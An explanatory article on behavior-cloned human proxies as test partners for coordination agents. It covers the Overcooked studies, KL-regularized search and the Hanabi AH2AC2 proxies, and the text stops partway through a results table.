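# Behavior-cloned human proxies as test partners for agents that interact with people

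## What a human proxy is and why agents are tested with one

A human proxy is a model, trained on recordings of people, that takes a person's place when researchers test an AI agent. The agent might share a kitchen with a player in a video game or play cards alongside them, and the test measures how well it works with someone it has never met. Most human proxies are made by behavior cloning, in which researchers record people doing a task and then train a model to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. Using these proxies became common in research on human-AI coordination after 2019, when researchers found that agents trained with copies of themselves did badly with other partners.

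Researchers also test agents with real people, but sparingly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, recruited 73 people through the crowd-work site Prolific to play a cooking game with six different agents, paying them an average of $19.46 an hour. The pay was modest, but people play far more slowly than a simulator. One 200-step game per person and agent comes to 87,600 steps, which the simulator used to train the agents can run in roughly three seconds, at about 30,000 frames a second. Developers want to test agents after every change to a training method, but each round with people requires recruitment and often an ethics board's approval. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, cite these burdens as one reason most AI evaluation leaves people out.

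Tests with real people also give noisy results. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first paired their agents with real players, but the players differed so much that only huge samples would have given a clear signal. Researchers also can't repeat such a test exactly, because people learn an agent's habits as they play with it. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, say they built proxies because human evaluation is "costly and difficult-to-reproduce".

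One substitute for a human partner is another agent of the same make, either a copy or the product of a separate training run. Another is a scripted partner, which follows written rules. In the 2015 round of PISA, the international school assessment, students solved problems with scripted computer partners so that every student taking a given task met the same behavior (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026). The third is a human proxy, a model trained on human data. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rates the cost of self-play copies as low, of human proxies as medium, because someone has to collect the human data, and of rule-based specialists as high. Unlike human players, all three are reproducible.

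### Policies, best responses and cloning

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. Put an agent with policy π beside a partner with policy μ, let them play many games, and the average score is J(π, μ). Self-play, which means training an agent with copies of itself as partners, looks for a π that makes J(π, π) high. The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that one partner:

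BR(μ) = the π that maximizes J(π, μ)

The two can come far apart, because a policy that scores very well with itself may score poorly with μ.

The procedure for finding a best response is simple once the partner's policy μ is available. The researcher builds the partner into the simulator, which at each step draws the partner's action from μ and applies it together with the agent's. The partner is then part of the agent's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training for reward) can find a best response. Knott and colleagues point out that this method would work for human partners if the human policy were known. Nobody has that policy, so researchers estimate one from data.

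Behavior cloning is the simplest estimate. It treats the recordings as a classification exercise, with the situation as input and the person's action as the correct label, and it adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln π(a | s) over all recorded pairs. Suppose the recordings hold ten moments at which a player stood on the same square with an onion in hand. Seven times the player went left around the counter and three times right. If the model gives left a probability of q, its loss at this square is

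L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

A model that gives left and right equal probability has an average loss of 0.693. One that gives left a probability of 0.9 has a higher average loss, 0.765, because its loss on each of the three rightward moves is 2.30. The minimum is 0.611, at q = 0.7, so training moves the model toward the frequencies in the data. The proxy must then use these frequencies to choose moves. It goes right about three times in ten if it samples from them, but never if it always takes the most likely action.

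Even the best model keeps a loss of 0.611, which comes from the variation in the players' own choices. Whatever a worse model adds to it is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)]

Here p stands for the players' frequencies and q for the model's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. For the model that put 0.9 on left, it is 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. Swapping p and q in this example gives 0.116, so the order matters. Researchers in this field also use KL divergence in regularised reinforcement learning, where they train a policy for reward but subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as one cloned from people. Dizdarević and colleagues built their proxies this way.

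The cross-entropy loss is computed only on situations that occur in the recordings. A new agent may well lead its partner into situations outside the recordings, where the clone's output is an extrapolation. This difference between the situations a model was trained on and those that arise in use is called distribution shift.

### Why a partner's mistake helps in one game and hurts in another

Self-play produced programs that beat human experts at Go without having trained against them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, attribute the programs' success to the competitive nature of the game and illustrate this with two small game trees. In both, the agent moves left or right, and then the person does.

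The competitive tree is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the agent gains the person loses. The agent therefore plans for the worst. It goes right, where a person playing well would answer left and hold it to 3. Suppose the person errs and answers right. The agent now gets 7. Its forecast of the person was wrong and it profited from the error, because the 3 was a floor. (Strictly, the floor belongs to an agent that has found the best worst-case play, which self-play only approximates.)

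In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because that branch leads to a payoff of 8 if the person makes the matching move. The person goes left instead, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game. The agent's plan relied on the person's help, so nothing guaranteed it a higher payoff. An agent that predicted the person better would have had reason to take the other branch.

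A team can fail in this way without anyone making a mistake. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agent in self-play can settle on a private convention with its copy, then keep following it with a person who doesn't know it. Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and must rely on hints. Agents trained together came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, a code that worked between them but that no person would guess.

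However, mixed teams of people and self-play agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which is some evidence that self-play agents can coordinate with people. Carroll and colleagues respond that those teams may have succeeded because of the agents' individual skill, with little coordination. Testing that explanation requires a game in which individual skill is not enough to do well.

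### The Overcooked kitchen

The 2019 experiments used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game about cooks in a crowded kitchen. Two cooks move on a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook has six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front, which can mean picking up an onion or setting one down on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out. Each game lasted 400 steps.

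The difficulty comes from the floor plan, and Carroll and colleagues designed five. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook stands closer to some jobs than to others. Coordination Ring is a loop where cooks heading in opposite directions block each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient but non-obvious method is to pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

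In one scene from the cooperative game, a soup is ready near the person, who is also close to the dishes, while the agent faces a second pot that still needs an onion. It would be most efficient for the person to fetch the onion and the agent to serve the soup, but most people would reach for a dish. An agent that plans for an optimal partner expects the person to fetch the onion, so it also goes for a dish, and the second pot doesn't get its onion.

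Overcooked has since become the standard test for zero-shot coordination, the problem of working with a new partner without further training. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that use it for this purpose.

### Training partners and test partners

Researchers can use a model of a person as a training partner or a test partner, and confusing the two uses invalidates the result. An agent learns a best response to a training partner in simulation, whereas a test partner is used to score the agent after training.

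Carroll and colleagues used separate data to clone the human models for training and testing. They randomly split roughly 16 recorded two-person games for each layout into two groups. From one group they cloned BC, the model used for training, and from the other they cloned H_Proxy, the model reserved for testing. They trained several candidates for each role and picked the pair by hand so that H_Proxy scored slightly higher than BC, reasoning that a clone usually plays somewhat worse than the person it copies. One agent, however, did train with H_Proxy, and its score served as a "gold standard", an estimate of the best that any agent could do with that partner.

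Agents are trained with one clone and tested with another because reinforcement learning exploits whatever raises the score, including a clone's errors in situations that its recordings never covered. If the same clone were used for both, exploiting those errors would count as skill at cooperation. Training the two clones on separate halves of the data only partly solves this problem, because both are made by the same method from the same pool of players and are likely to share some faults. Carroll and colleagues conceded that their training clone, BC, was in all likelihood closer to their test clone, H_Proxy, than to a real human, and they also tested their agents with 60 people.

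Researchers now commonly test agents in layers, with AI partners, human proxies and real people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports separate results for each, using the cloned proxy supplied in the public Overcooked code, and Zhang and colleagues do much the same. Anyone can tune an agent to a public proxy, so Dizdarević and colleagues keep theirs on a server and let other teams test agents with it only after they preregister the experiment.

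### When the agent must learn the goal as well

An Overcooked agent is given the scoring rule and only has to coordinate. In reward learning, the system must infer what a person, called the teacher, wants from that person's demonstrations, choices or feedback. In one common version, the teacher picks the better of two short clips of behavior. The system fits a reward function whose predicted choices match the teacher's, using the same cross-entropy loss as in cloning, and then trains for that reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used a scripted teacher in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for such methods, because they found real teachers too slow for comparing algorithms and because nobody can look up a person's true reward function to check what the system learned. A scripted teacher is a program that answers from a known reward function by a hand-written rule, with deliberate errors in some versions.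 A human proxy in that role would be a learned teacher, fitted to data from people instead of written by hand.

### Which partner should decide

Researchers disagree about which of these partners should be the final test of an agent. Dizdarević and colleagues favor learned proxies because human strategies are the ones an agent will actually meet. They argue that a good imitation of those strategies, trained on more than 100,000 recorded games and available to every research group on the same terms, gives the field a common standard that trials with people cannot.

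Wang and colleagues doubt that clones mimic people well enough. They prefer partners designed to differ from one another, which they produce by rewarding each for particular behaviors. Knott and colleagues write their tests by hand, as short scenes with one clearly right response. For example, the partner has walked away from the keyboard, and the agent should take over the cooking. Their argument is a reason to doubt small trials with people as well as proxies, because a rare situation that no participant produces will still occur once an agent has enough users.

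Kulveit and colleagues argue that neither kind of substitute can settle whether a system is ready for use. They accept surrogates for quick screening and early design work, but they expect current ones based on language models to underrepresent fatigue, emotion, cognitive biases and the variety of real users. These surrogates include user simulators, which play the user in a conversation with an AI assistant. Much of the dispute depends on whether tests with a substitute rank agents in the same order as tests with people, which researchers could measure. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely test this directly.

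## The case for learned proxies: the Overcooked experiments

Carroll and colleagues tested their agents with a cloned partner and then with real people, so their 2019 study is also an early check on whether the two tests agree. Their own question was about training. They expected agents trained only with other agents to do much worse with people, and expected human data to improve performance significantly.

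### From 76 recorded games to ten clones

The recordings came from pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each pair played on a web page for about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the games later used to score the agents. Carroll and colleagues kept 76 games after discarding those that ended early and those in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could have scored alone.

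| Layout | Approximate minimum score | Games kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 |

At 20 points a soup, a pair had to serve at least 11 soups in Cramped Room for its data to be kept. (The minimum for Forced Coordination is odd, since one person alone can't serve anything there.) Because of this filter, the clones copy pairs who worked together at least passably, so testing with them can't show how an agent copes with someone who is confused or barely trying.

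Both cooks choose an action at every step, so each game gives two recordings. Each clone was given half of a layout's games, usually about eight, which contained roughly 19,000 recorded choices. Carroll and colleagues fitted the clone to 85% of that data and used the rest to check it.

Because they had so little data, they gave the clone a summary of 64 hand-picked numbers instead of the whole kitchen. Most of these gave the positions, relative to the cook, of the other player, the serving area, the dispensers, the closest onion, dish and soup, and the closest pot in each state from empty to ready. The rest covered the cook's location, the direction it faced and whether it stood next to an empty counter. The network had two layers of 64 units. The summary doesn't include earlier moves, so the clone can't learn its partner's habits.

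The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. Some of the clones' behavior in these tests therefore comes from a hand-written rule rather than from human data, though the researchers saw no sign that the rule changed anything else. They had also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains an imitator to fool a classifier that tells human play from imitation, but behavior cloning gave better models.

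When each clone played with a copy of itself, most scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but they scored significantly lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The clones in *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) also learned from a small set of human games, but they were much worse, standing in one place most of the time.

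### Agents with and without a model of the partner

Three of the agents used no human data. The first learned by self-play. The second came from population-based training, in which three agents train with one another and an altered copy of the best periodically replaces the worst. Carroll and colleagues thought this variety might prepare an agent for new partners. The third was a joint planner, which worked out the best plan for both cooks, made its own first move, observed what its partner did, and then planned again.

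Three more agents used the training clone. The simplest was the clone itself, which took the agent's place and imitated a person. A second planner chose its moves assuming that its partner would act as the clone did. The clone-trained agent used reinforcement learning, with the clone as its training partner.

An agent trained with a competent clone from the start often learned to let the clone earn the points alone. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play, in which the agent plays with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. In Cramped Room, the replacement ran from 500,000 to 3 million steps into training. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

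All of these agents knew the scoring rule. *Human-AI Collaboration*, a blog post by one of the study's authors, explains that an agent in real use would have to both learn what a person wants and coordinate with them. Deep reinforcement learning has trouble doing both at once, so the team studied coordination alone.

### What the gold standard isolates

An agent could score badly with the test clone simply because the clone is a poor cook. The gold-standard agent, which trained with the test clone itself, helps to separate this from a failure of coordination. Write S for the self-play agent, H for the test clone and G for the gold-standard agent. The self-play agent's drop in score, when the test clone replaces its copy, then splits into two costs:

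J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)]

The first bracket is the loss from the partner's weakness, the points that even an agent familiar with this partner loses. The second is the loss from mismatch, the points that the self-play agent loses because it prepared for a different partner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 80 with the test clone, while the gold-standard agent scores 150 with the test clone. Of the 120 points the self-play agent loses, 50 are due to the test clone being a weaker player and 70 to the mismatch between the agent and the clone. If the clone-trained agent scores 120 with the test clone, it recovers 40 of those 70 points. Carroll and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall, 30 points in this example, to differences between the training clone and the test clone.

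The split is approximate because reinforcement learning may not find the true best response, and the gold-standard agent can exploit the test clone's quirks, including errors that no person would make. Even an agent that understood people perfectly might therefore be unable to recover some of the loss from mismatch if it had never encountered this clone.

### Results with the test clone

For the agents trained by reinforcement learning, Carroll and colleagues averaged results over 100 games with the test clone and repeated the training five times. They also swapped the cooks' starting positions, which mattered most in the lopsided kitchens, such as Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination.

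The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with their own kind. When paired with the test clone, they struggled to match even the imitation agent, which had never been trained to score points and fell far short of the gold standard. The clone-trained agent outscored the self-play and population-trained agents and came closer to the gold standard. Since it did much better than the self-play agent with the same weak partner, the self-play agent's drop in score was partly due to a mismatch with that partner.

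Carroll and colleagues also watched the games and speculated about what went wrong. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot and would stand waiting for its soup while its partner filled the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually acted as if traffic went one way around the loop, and they kept colliding with a partner who came the other way. The clone-trained agent took the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect soup, even if someone was in the way, but tended to adapt to its partner's route when carrying onions.

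Two self-play agents usually scored highest, but a team of agent and clone outscored them from one pair of starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. The researchers suspect that the clone's side of that kitchen is hard to learn by reinforcement learning, which would explain why imitating recorded human play worked better there than millions of steps of self-play training.

The planners took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues ran them in only two layouts, for 100 steps, and multiplied the scores by four. The joint planner scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the test clone, it scored far below the gold standard, largely because it planned for a partner who moves efficiently, and human play is much slower. A planner that used the test clone as its model of the partner did well, but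 the one that used the training clone often got stuck and earned little or nothing.

This happened because the researchers, to keep the search manageable, had every clone take its most likely action each time. A clone with no memory then does the same thing whenever the same situation comes up. Suppose the planner waits for its partner to step aside because the training clone would have done so, but the test clone stays put. Nothing has changed, so the planner makes the same plan and waits again. Loops like this lasted until the end of the game.

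An approximate human model thus helped an agent that learned from a partner whose choices were partly random, but badly hurt an agent that planned around a deterministic partner. The near-zero scores are partly a product of the test, since a person stuck in the same kitchen would probably have moved.

### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or clone-trained). The clone-trained agent did better than both others in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. In some layouts, a person and the clone-trained agent scored significantly more than two people playing together.

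Agent type had a significant effect in an analysis of variance, F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01. In follow-up tests corrected for multiple comparisons, the clone-trained agent did better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

These figures leave out 41 games. In some, the person did nothing or the game was cut short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues thought that these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were trying to find out how it would fail. The exclusions were spread fairly evenly, with 15 games removed for the population-trained agent, 11 for the self-play agent and 15 for the clone-trained agent. With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent still had a significant lead over the population-trained agent (p < .01), but its lead over the self-play agent was no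 longer significant (p = .06). The overall effect weakened to F(2, 250) = 4.10, which corresponds to a p of about .02, although the paper prints p < .01.

Whether to exclude those games depends on the purpose of the test. The question in 2019 was about cooperation between willing partners, which those games don't measure. A developer about to release an agent would want to keep the games, because real users will also test how it reacts.

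Another problem is that the number 224 reflects the number of games, but only 60 people took part. One person's five games are not independent, since a skilled player will tend to do well in all of them, so the test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. One conference reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noticed that only two layouts had error bars that didn't overlap, and asked for larger studies in more varied environments. Another worried about learning effects, because people seemed to have played the layouts in a fixed order. All three groups in the user study had the same order, so practice can't explain the differences between agents, but it does make the layouts hard to compare with each other.

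### Why the advantage shrank with people

The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup always goes right and then down to deliver it, even when its partner is in the way and another route is open. People eventually learn this and keep out of the way. The test clone can't learn, so the agent's rigid habits keep slowing the pair down. The clone-trained agent has fewer such habits, so a partner gains less by adapting to it.

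If this explanation is right, testing with the clone exaggerates the harm done by inflexible agents, and people should improve more over the course of a game with a self-play agent than with the clone-trained one. The paper does not test whether they do.

The difference may have other causes. The two clones were similar, which gave the clone-trained agent an advantage in simulation. The agents also differed slightly between the two tests, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the user study and reran the simulations, but didn't repeat the study with people.

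Carroll and colleagues speculate that the quality of the clone also explains some of the variation between layouts. The clones were poor in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so the agent may have trained for a partner unlike the people it met. They speculate that the problem from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages was instead that reinforcement learning worked badly and produced an agent that left most of the hard work to its partner.

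The researchers also used the games with people to check how well each model predicted human moves. Both clones did reasonably well by cross-entropy loss, although they had learned only from games between two people. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people poorly, often giving almost no probability to the move the person actually made. To keep the calculation from overflowing, the researchers counted any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss on a single move to 6.9. This mainly lowered the losses of the self-play and population-trained policies, which were still higher than the clones' losses.

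### Knowledge of people, or only robustness?

Carroll and colleagues raise an alternative explanation themselves. A clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with it sees more kinds of situations. This variety might explain the whole benefit, in which case any erratic partner would have worked as well and the human recordings were unnecessary.

They thought this unlikely, for two reasons. Population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet the population-trained agent failed in much the same way as the self-play agent. And a planner can plan from any situation, however unfamiliar, yet the joint planner also did badly with the test clone. The first argument is weak, because a population of three agents that train together for the same reward may not be very varied. The second is better, because it shows that wrong expectations about a partner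 hurt performance even when unfamiliar situations are not a problem. But the planner that used the training clone got stuck, so the planning results support only exact knowledge of the partner, not an approximate human model.

The most direct check would be to train an agent with a partner that is as erratic as the clone but built without human data, and then test the agent with people. In their reply to the reviews, Carroll and colleagues mention a comparison with a noisily optimal partner, which generally plays well but makes random errors, but the published paper doesn't include it.

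Later work has made the robustness explanation more plausible. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses any of several buttons. Each button controls two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which one lights up. The other player sees the bulb and has to name the animal. Whether the number is odd or even always identifies the animal, so the players don't need to agree on anything in advance. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each had seen only the bulbs its own partner used. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

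They then tried a similar idea in the five Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, let them play in all possible pairs and saved every tenth situation from these games. The agents then went back to self-play, with each game starting from one of the saved situations. The researchers repeated this cycle ten times during training. No agent trained with another, so they couldn't develop shared conventions. The table gives average scores.

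| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures with new partners in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor benchmark for zero-shot coordination. The scores in Forced Coordination fit this explanation well. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the agents still scored 71 and 44 points less with others than with themselves, so unfamiliar situations may not be the only cause there.

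The experiment also has limited bearing on people. The saved situations came from games among the same ten agents that later served as test partners, so each agent had practised in the situations its future partners tended to create, but people create different ones. In Cramped Room, separately trained agents work together almost perfectly. Yet Gessler and colleagues report that when a person plays there with the agents Carroll and colleagues released and leaves plates on several counters, the agents may stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. The clone-trained agent had this problem too, so training with a clone had not made it robust to everything a person might do.

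Robustness to any partner cannot replace knowledge of people when success depends on a convention. In the discussion under *Human-AI Collaboration*, one reply imagines two players who must say the same word, either "heads" or "tails", without consulting each other. Two people can probably manage it, but an agent that has to be ready for any partner has no basis for choosing either word. Overcooked depends less on conventions, since the players can see each other and adjust. The 2019 results therefore show that training with a clone helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the clone's resemblance to people.

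### The evidence for testing with a clone

This uncertainty matters more for test partners than for training partners. A training partner only has to help the agent learn useful habits, and a crude clone may do that. Carroll and colleagues suggest training with a collection of human models that needn't be accurate, as long as together they cover the range of human behavior. A test partner has to meet a stricter standard, because agents that score higher with it should also score higher with people, and a clone's success in training can't show that they will.

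In the study's one relevant comparison, the clone-trained agent did better than the self-play and population-trained agents with both the test clone and the 60 participants. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only three agents, one of which had trained with a clone closely related to the test clone. Carroll and colleagues did not test the imitation agent, the planners or the gold-standard agent with people. They infer that the clone-trained agent would also beat imitation, because in some layouts a person playing with it outscored two people playing together, and imitators rarely do better than those they copy.

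Games between people and the gold-standard agent would have been especially useful because that agent, by design, did best of the learning agents with the test clone. If it had done no better with people than the clone-trained agent did, its higher scores on the proxy test would have reflected familiarity with one clone rather than greater skill with people.

Researchers still build test partners from the 2019 recordings. Zhang and colleagues use 70% of the games for the training clone and 30% for the test clone. That leaves five games for the test clone in most layouts and three in Forced Coordination, so the test clone for that layout imitates at most six people. Liang and colleagues also use a held-out clone as an automatic test, but they treat play with real people as the standard.

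Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a very simple human model because they reasoned that if it helped, better models would help more. They proposed giving the model a memory, so that it could learn during a game, or building in assumptions about how people plan. They also suggested recording people with the latest agent, retraining the clone on those games and repeating the process as the agent changes. The training data would then cover the situations that the agent creates, but making new recordings for every new agent would bring back much of the expense that led researchers to use proxies.

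## The case for stronger proxies: imitation combined with reinforcement learning

A clone does worst in situations the recordings don't cover, and recording people with every new agent is expensive. Researchers have therefore tried improving the cloned policy by search or reinforcement learning, with a penalty for deviating from the original clone. They hope to produce a proxy that plays as well as the people it replaces and still plays like them.

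More data alone may not be enough. Each chess program in the Maia family learned by cloning from roughly 10 million online games. The strongest version imitates players rated 1900 to 1999, yet it plays clearly below that level except in the fastest games. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, suspected that stronger players plan further ahead, and that this is hard to copy for a program that chooses a move directly from the position.

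### Search that stays close to a clone

Their remedy, piKL, adds the planning back. The program looks ahead from the current situation and estimates Q(a), the future reward it can expect after each action a. It then picks the policy with the highest expected reward, minus λ times the KL divergence from the clone. For a single decision the answer has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ c(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

c(a) is the clone's probability for the action, and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clone would give a hint with probability 0.7 and play a card with probability 0.3, and that search estimates that playing the card is worth one point more. The probability of playing the card rises to only 0.32 with λ = 10, but to 0.54 with λ = 1 and 0.98 with λ = 0.2. A move that the clone makes once in a thousand times stays rare at λ = 1 (about 0.3%) even with the same one-point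 advantage, so the method mostly chooses among moves that people already make.

In chess and Go, a moderate amount of search made the models stronger and better at predicting people's moves. The strongest Maia model's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and a Go model's from 57.8% to 58.5%, while the versions with search won more than 85% of games against the plain clones. The gain was smaller for weak players (51.1% to 51.3% for those rated around 1100), as expected if they plan less. When Jacob and colleagues let the search depart too far from the clone, accuracy fell below the clone's. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, one setting of λ matched the clone's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much.

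### Starting from skill

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, reversed the order. They first trained a network by self-play until it was good at Overcooked, then used its weights as the starting point for cloning. They reasoned that people are usually closer to optimal than to random, so it is better to start with a network that already plays well and use the scarce human data to teach it how people fall short.

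They tested this with a simulated human, a program partly fitted to real play. It played one game in each of 40 kitchens, and they trained the clones on half of these games. An ordinary clone, which started from random weights, scored zero in all five test kitchens. The clone that started from self-play weights delivered soups and came much closer to the simulated human's score.

However, the two clones had almost the same prediction loss. The simulated human, like real players, waited on about 55% of time steps, and the ordinary clone had lowered its loss mainly by overestimating the probability of waiting. A model can therefore predict a person's moves about as well as another model does and still be useless as a partner. Yang and colleagues warn that matching a person's score doesn't prove that a model plays like that person either, because a model that had memorised the recordings would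 also match it.

### Hanabi

The largest attempt to build proxies this way uses Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5 in every color. The team must build each color up from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, so a perfect game is worth 25. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- give a hint, which costs one of eight shared tokens and points out every card of one color or one rank in a teammate's hand;
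- discard a card, which earns a token back;
- play a card, hoping that it comes next in its color.

Each wrong play loses the team a life. The third wrong play ends the game, and under the scoring used here the team gets zero regardless of its progress.

Players can't communicate everything with the few hints they have, so experienced players agree on extra meanings for hints. On the site hanab.live, they follow a large written collection called the H-group conventions. For example, players normally discard the oldest card they have had no hint about, so a hint about that card may mean "keep this", while a hint about another card may mean "play this". A partner who doesn't know the conventions will misread many hints.

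Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, had already applied piKL to the game. They trained a clone on about 235,000 unfiltered games from another site, BoardGameArena, where the average score was only 15.88. The clone scored 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself, partly because it always took its most likely move and so avoided many of the players' occasional errors. They then had the clone play 250,000 new games with piKL search, using several values of λ to imitate different levels of skill, and trained new clones on those games. This took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. The new clones scored between 21.8 and 22.7.

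Hu and colleagues used these models as partners to train the piKL agent, and tested it with people. Fifty-six players of mixed ability each played one game with the piKL agent, one with an agent trained with the ordinary clone, and one with a human expert. The average scores were 17.18, 16.73 and 14.54 respectively, with standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5, so the two agents were indistinguishable. In a second experiment, experts played over 100 games with each agent and averaged 22.23 with the piKL agent and 21.21 with the other (p = 0.097). The piKL agent also used regularised training and searched during play. Nobody tested these parts separately, so its small lead can't be attributed to the better human model.

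Hu and colleagues reported that the agent trained with the ordinary clone scored 23.19 with that clone but 16.73 with the mixed group of players. They took the high score with such a weak partner as a sign that the agent had overfitted to the clone.

### Building the challenge proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues applied the idea to testing in 2025 with the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, or AH2AC2. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played by H-group conventions. The average scores were 23.09 and 22.94 respectively, far above the BoardGameArena average. The lowest scores were 1 and 2, so no game in the data ended with a team losing all its lives. The small part of the data that the team released is just as skewed toward high scores. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports a mean of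 about 23.4 for the released two-player games, against 18.5 for another sample from hanab.live, and attributes some differences in play to this selection. The proxies therefore represent experienced players in games that went well, much as the Overcooked clones copied pairs who already worked together passably.

Training had two stages. The first was ordinary cloning, using a network that, unlike the Overcooked clones, has a memory of the game so far. The researchers shuffled the colors at random so that the network could not treat red differently from blue. After each pass through the data, they had the clone play 5,000 games with a copy of itself and kept the version with the best average score.

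In the second stage the clone practised with copies of itself for 5 billion steps. The reinforcement-learning method was IPPO, in which each player learns separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings. The full loss was

L = (1 − λ) · L_IPPO + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy)

The first term falls as the score rises. The second grows as the proxy's probabilities move away from the clone's, and it grows fastest when the proxy almost stops making a move that the clone makes often. As λ approaches 0, the penalty disappears and training becomes ordinary self-play that started from a human-like policy. As λ approaches 1, the score no longer matters, and the proxy does best by copying the clone exactly, including its fatal errors.

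To see what happens between these extremes, Dizdarević and colleagues trained eight versions of one two-player clone. That clone averaged 19.53 points when paired with a copy of itself and predicted 67.4% of human moves in held-out games. The first two columns of results show the number of games out of 5,000.

| λ | Perfect games | Zero-score games | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0 | 32.7% |
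| 0.01 | 247 | 0 | 43.3% |
| 0.08 | 1,351 | 0 | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 1,599 | 0 | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 1,821 | 0 | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 1,564 | 3 | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 1,280 | 21 | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 1,166 | 113 | 66.8% |

With no penalty, the policy never lost all its lives and had a better average than the clone, but it predicted only a third of human moves and did badly when paired with the clone because it had developed its own conventions. With a weight of 0.01, the policy still predicted only 43.3% of human moves and did badly with the clone. Policies with weights of 0.08 or more worked well with the clone, but at the largest weights some games scored zero again. For the actual proxies, the researchers chose λ = 0.3 and 0.2 for two players, and 0.1 and 0.15 for three players, where the clones had far more flaws to correct.

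### What the extra training repaired

Two proxies play the two-player game and two play the three-player game. The table compares each proxy with the clone it started from, across 5,000 games with copies of itself. Each clone's average is its proxy's average minus the reported improvement.

| Proxy | Clone's mean score | Proxy's mean score | Clone's zero-score games | Proxy's zero-score games |
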